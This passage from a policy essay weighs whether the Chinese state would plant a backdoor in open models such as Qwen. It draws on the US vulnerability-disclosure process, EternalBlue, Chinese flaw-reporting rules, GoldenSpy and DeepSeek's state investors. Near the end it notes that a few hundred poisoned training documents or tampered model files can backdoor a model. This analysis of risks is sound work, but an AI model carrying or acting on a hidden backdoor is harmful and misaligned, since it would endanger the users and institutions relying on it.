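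The fifth premise, that the people who decide know about the harm at home and give it weight, therefore needs its own evidence. In the earlier example with heavy domestic use and an imperfect trigger, sabotage had an expected gain of 50 and an expected loss of 94, of which 30 came from foreign reactions and 64 fell at home. Suppose an agency counts the foreign reactions in full but only a fraction w of the harm at home. It will go ahead if

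50 > 30 + 64w,

which is true when w is below about 0.31. With a perfectly selective trigger, the harm at home is only 24, and the agency will go ahead when w is below about 0.83. An agency with a good trigger would only have to overlook a fifth of the domestic harm to choose sabotage that was bad for the country.

Nobody can measure w directly. The nearest evidence is how intelligence services have treated security flaws in software that their own countries use.

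### The American procedure

When an American agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will normally fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw for hacking. Americans often run the same software, so the choice resembles the one Beijing would face over Qwen. Since 2010 the United States has had a procedure for this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means different agencies' interests in a flaw.

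The White House's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity and to protecting critical infrastructure and the American economy. Domestic reliance is a formal part of the decision, because under the charter's annex reviewers are to ask where a product is used, how widely, and how much its users rely on its security.

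The journalist Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, explains how a US government board decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The agency that found the flaw recommends one or the other, and the other agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, they vote. The board includes the CIA, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, but also the departments of State, Energy and Homeland Security. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision a year later.

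This does lead to disclosures. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that it reconsidered after reviewing them in earlier years, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Katie Moussouris, a former adviser to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, told Zetter that each time those ten had come up before, the reviewers must have decided that the risk had not grown enough for agencies to stop using them. The government did not say how many other flaws it kept.

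The procedure also has large gaps. The agencies did not follow it between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it did so internally. The procedure exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government shares under a written understanding. Most of it is policy, not law, so a president can change it. Hospitals, companies and ordinary users have no seat on the board, and the public doesn't know how often the agencies that hack outvote the ones that defend.

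Even a well-meaning board would find it hard to estimate how much its own country relies on a model. Moussouris, who used to work at Microsoft, says the company struggles to work out how many medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code. Finding out who depends on Qwen would be harder still, because anyone can copy, adapt and rename the weights.

### EternalBlue

*The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite*, by emptywheel, recounts how former NSA employees described EternalBlue, the agency's secret Windows exploit, to the Washington Post. One said the intelligence from it was "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". The US military was itself running vulnerable versions of Windows when the NSA started using the exploit.

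People inside the NSA saw the danger, and some argued for telling Microsoft, according to SC Magazine. The security expert Schneier notes in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that many national security and critical infrastructure systems contained the flawed software, yet the flaw went unpatched. The Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, so it began using it by early 2012 at the latest. Other agencies were not taking part in the review procedure at that time, so they probably had no say in the original decision.

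The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool. The patch came out in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers' leak, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. In May, hackers used a modified version of the tool to spread WannaCry, malware that locked files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries, including some in hospitals. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack. The NotPetya malware used the same exploit in June.

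Microsoft criticised the NSA for keeping the flaw secret. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser, replied that the United States was "extremely careful" with such decisions (Fortune, 2017). The NSA may have been right for the country as a whole, since it got years of valuable intelligence and most of WannaCry's victims were abroad. But American hospitals and the Pentagon unknowingly bore a risk for years, because they would have had no patch if the theft had happened in 2013 and the NSA had not noticed.

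The NSA takes some account of harm at home. Its director said that it disclosed 91% of the flaws it found, though the other 9% might include the most dangerous ones. Daniel (2026), writing with Jason Healey of Columbia University in *After the Flood*, recalls that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because those flaws were so dangerous. The American evidence suggests that w is well above zero but below one, and that it falls when a flaw is especially useful.

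### Keeping a flaw and planting one

Microsoft accidentally created the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and American computers would have contained it even if the NSA had never existed. The NSA prolonged the danger by keeping the flaw secret, whereas a state that planted a backdoor in Qwen would create the danger itself.

An agency can keep a flaw secret by doing nothing, but it needs a developer's help, even if unwitting, to plant a backdoor. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to plant one, some of Alibaba's engineers and managers would have to know, and they would understand how many Chinese customers they were putting at risk. They might be too frightened to refuse, but they could explain the danger to officials who had not thought about it.

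Keeping a flaw secret is also easier to reverse than planting a backdoor in an open model. The NSA could warn Microsoft about a flaw, and Microsoft could send its customers a patch, but Alibaba can't patch the copies of Qwen that Chinese offices have already downloaded. Investigators who find an ordinary flaw may never learn that an agency knew about it, but if they find a planted backdoor, they are likely to ask who planted it.

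For these reasons, an official who would keep a flaw secret might still refuse to plant one. Evidence about kept flaws is therefore a better guide to how agencies weigh domestic harm than to whether they would commit sabotage. But some agencies will plant a flaw when they trust that only they hold the key to it, as the NSA probably did in Dual_EC, a standard that Americans used.

Automated searches for flaws may also change the choice. Daniel expects AI to uncover a great many. If rivals and software makers soon find most accidental flaws, a secret stock of them will lose value faster, and an intelligence service may become more interested in weaknesses that only it knows how to use.

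### Chinese rules on software flaws

China has published nothing like the American charter, so outsiders have to infer its priorities from what its agencies do. The Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home, runs one of the country's public databases of software flaws, which Chinese companies use to find out what they need to fix.

In October 2017 Recorded Future found that this database listed a flaw 13 days after the first public disclosure on average, compared with 33 days for the American equivalent. A month later the company reported that the database was slower to list some of the most serious flaws. One of these, in Microsoft Office, let an attacker take over a computer through a document. The American database listed it on 12 April 2017, and the Chinese one more than seven weeks later. In the meantime, the security firm Proofpoint saw a hacking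 group that it links to China use the flaw against financial analysts who covered Russia and neighbouring countries.

Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably checking whether its hackers could use serious flaws before it told the Chinese public about them. In March 2018 the company looked again at 268 flaws that the database had listed unusually late, and found that somebody had changed the publication dates of 267 of them so that the delays disappeared. A slow review of complicated cases could also have caused the delays, but it would have given little reason to hide them.

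If Recorded Future is right, the ministry left Chinese users of Microsoft Office less informed so that its hackers could keep attacking foreigners. The harm was limited because Microsoft had already released a patch that protected anyone who installed it. The delay was therefore milder than the NSA's silence about EternalBlue, but in both cases a spy agency accepted some risk to its own country's computers.

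Rules that took effect in September 2021 gave the state earlier knowledge of flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry's reporting system passes information to bodies including part of the Ministry of State Security. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules might explain a rise in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws, though an improvement in the hackers' skills could also explain it.

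The rules also have a defensive purpose. They require companies to fix flaws promptly, and early reports could help the industry ministry warn the owners of power stations and banks. Outsiders can't see which ministry prevails when the industry ministry wants a quick fix and the security ministry wants to wait a few more weeks.

In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program found on a huge number of servers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry complained that the company had not promptly informed the ministry too, and suspended a partnership with it for six months. Alibaba also publishes the Qwen models. If one of its engineers found a backdoor in the weights, the company would have good reason to tell the government before its users, although it is unclear whether rules written for flaws in software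 and hardware would cover a hidden behaviour in a model.

### GoldenSpy

GoldenSpy comes closer to planted sabotage, but nobody has publicly proved who was behind it. In June 2020 the American security firm Trustwave reported that a Chinese bank had told a foreign technology company to install a program for paying local taxes. The program worked, but about two hours after installation it silently added a second program, which Trustwave named GoldenSpy. GoldenSpy gave whoever controlled it full power over the computer, including the ability to install other software, and it stayed there even if the company removed the tax program.

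The tax program came from the Golden Tax department of Aisino, a company with a state-owned parent. Trustwave could not establish whether Aisino had added the backdoor deliberately, whether someone else had added it, or whether the bank knew. A few days after Trustwave's announcement, the tax program began downloading a tool that deleted GoldenSpy, all traces of it, and itself. Whoever sent the tool controlled the update channel and wanted the evidence gone, which suggests someone at the company or with access to it, but not necessarily the government. Trustwave later found an older backdoor, GoldenHelper, in another Chinese tax program. In July the FBI warned American companies operating in China about both.

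The number of Chinese victims is unknown, though it would matter most for the argument from domestic use. Chinese companies also use Aisino's tax software. If their copies contained GoldenSpy and the state was responsible, then a Chinese agency exposed a large share of the country's own businesses to reach some foreign firms. If only foreign companies received the backdoor, the case is instead an example of giving clean versions to users at home. If the culprit was a rogue employee or a criminal, the case is not evidence of how the state weighs domestic harm, though it shows how a backdoor can be hidden in software that Chinese businesses have to trust.

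### Agencies with a stake in the models

Other parts of the Chinese state would have strong reasons to oppose sabotage, if they knew about it. Open models have become part of Beijing's industrial and foreign policy. Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, a day after 29 countries had signed up to a new AI organisation based in the city. Webster writes that open models put Chinese technology in offices around the world, earn China goodwill, and may bring its cloud companies more customers. The Asia Society adds that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

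Webster also thinks Beijing would worry about being blamed if a Chinese model caused a disaster, and compares this with the recriminations over Covid. That worry is about dangerous abilities spreading by accident, but a discovered backdoor would be worse, since China could not claim it was unintended. These losses come from foreign reactions rather than harm to Chinese users. They still give the officials who promote Chinese technology a reason to defend the models' integrity, which would also benefit Chinese hospitals.

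The state has also begun to invest directly. The Asia Society calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned", which is accurate but could easily mislead, because a state AI fund held only about 0.28% of the company in July 2026, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). In early August the founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese company, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026).

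A second funding round in October then raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports that state investors supplied 27% of this money. Their share of the first round was 2%, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, which summarised reporting by The Information. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the combined stake of all the second-round investors at 17.3%. The state investors' 27% of that stake is 4.7% of DeepSeek, or about 5% with the AI fund's earlier stake.

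State investors also have little formal control. Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, explains that investors in both DeepSeek rounds invested through partnerships that Liang manages and got no votes. The exception was the state AI fund's direct stake from the first round. The state owns a larger share of Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company to government bodies.

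At DeepSeek's latest valuation, a 5% stake is worth about $4.6 billion, which is not much for the Chinese state but could matter to a single company. China Mobile invested about 8 billion yuan and also offers DeepSeek through its cloud. If someone exposed a backdoor, China Mobile would lose money on its investment and have to reassure its customers. State firms of that size can reach senior officials. But like the hospital, they can only object to a plan they have heard of, and an investor without a vote has no right to be told.

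The reported talks about restricting exports of AI models suggest that one part of the system may know little about what another is doing. The Asia Society offers three explanations for why laboratory leaders felt no pressure to close their models while officials were discussing such limits: the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restrictions were narrower than the reports implied. If agencies can be so poorly coordinated on a trade policy, a secret operation could easily go ahead without involving the ministries responsible for hospitals and banks.

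In 2026, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, the Ministry of State Security warned Chinese users that reaching American models through unofficial resellers may expose them to weak encryption, secretly substituted models and possible backdoors for spying. The ministry evidently understands how a compromised model could hurt Chinese users, so it could not claim to be unaware of the harm a backdoor in Qwen might do. However, warning people off American products requires no sacrifice from the ministry and serves its rivalry with the United States. Giving up a useful operation to protect Chinese companies would be much better evidence of restraint, but there is no public example of the ministry doing so.

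China's concentration of power could partly make up for these divisions. Xi heads the Communist Party's commissions for national security, cyberspace and the military. An order to sabotage the country's best-known models might be important enough to reach him, and a leader responsible for both spying and the economy would put w closer to one than an intelligence chief would. But he would still depend on subordinates to estimate the risk, and officials who have promised him results may be tempted to understate it.

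### War and crisis

In a war over Taiwan, the generals would gain influence over the decision and the officials who promote exports would lose it. The gain from disabling an enemy's software would rise, and foreign reactions would matter less because China would already face sanctions and lost trade. In the earlier example, doubling the gain from sabotage brings its expected value to 100. If the 30 points of foreign reactions disappear, only the 64 points of harm at home weigh against the operation, and that harm would have to rise by more than half to stop it.

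L might well rise during a war, because a model that misfires in a military headquarters or a port is more dangerous then, and the enemy would be searching for ways to turn the backdoor against China. But leaders at war also accept civilian losses that they would not accept in peacetime, so w could fall as L rose.

A state could wait for a war before deciding to use the backdoor, but it would have to plant it in peacetime, when the economic ministries have more influence and war is uncertain. Foreign companies need months or years to build a model into their work, and they would probably stop downloading Chinese models once fighting began.

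Splitting the decision this way may weaken the restraint, because an official who plants a backdoor can tell himself that nobody will ever use it and that he is only giving the leadership an option. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had placed themselves in the networks of American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. If the agencies are right, part of the Chinese state already makes preparations of this kind. Those intrusions posed no comparable risk to Chinese computers, whereas a backdoor in Qwen would endanger Chinese users from the first day, including through the risk that someone else takes control of it. In a long crisis, the state might have time to move its most important offices to clean models under the pretext of a general security alert.

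### People whom the restraint does not bind

Even if every agency in Beijing fully counted the harm at home, somebody else could put a backdoor in a Chinese model. An employee who took a bribe to do it would bear almost none of the damage. Criminals want money and have no duty to protect Chinese hospitals. Some Russian-speaking ransomware groups avoid computers whose language is set to Russian, but probably because they fear the local police, not because they rely on those computers.

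Outsiders may be able to sabotage a model without access to its developer, because a few hundred poisoned documents in its training data can be enough. Fedasiuk points out that people can contribute to AI software anonymously over the internet. Outsiders can also tamper with the copies that users download. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, though many of those files may have been harmless. In July 2025 another firm, Pillar Security, described a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file of which there were 1.5 million copies. Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security problem.

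A foreign intelligence service might even target Qwen or DeepSeek because Chinese ministries, police and army units use them. The more the Chinese state depends on a model, the more an American, Indian or Taiwanese service could learn by compromising it. Domestic reliance therefore discourages Beijing from sabotaging the model but makes it a better target for Beijing's rivals. Those rivals are also restrained when their own companies use the same weights, as many American start-ups do. But the Juniper episode shows that intruders will take over a widely used American product when they think they can control who benefits.

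China's reliance also gives it a reason to look for backdoors that others have planted, which could make its models safer for everyone. But if the Ministry of State Security found one, it would face the same choice as the NSA did with the flaw in Windows. It could have the developer publish clean weights and warn users everywhere, or it could quietly protect a few Chinese offices and keep the backdoor for use against foreigners. If it kept the backdoor, the officials involved might feel much less responsible for the Chinese users they left exposed, because the state had not planted it.
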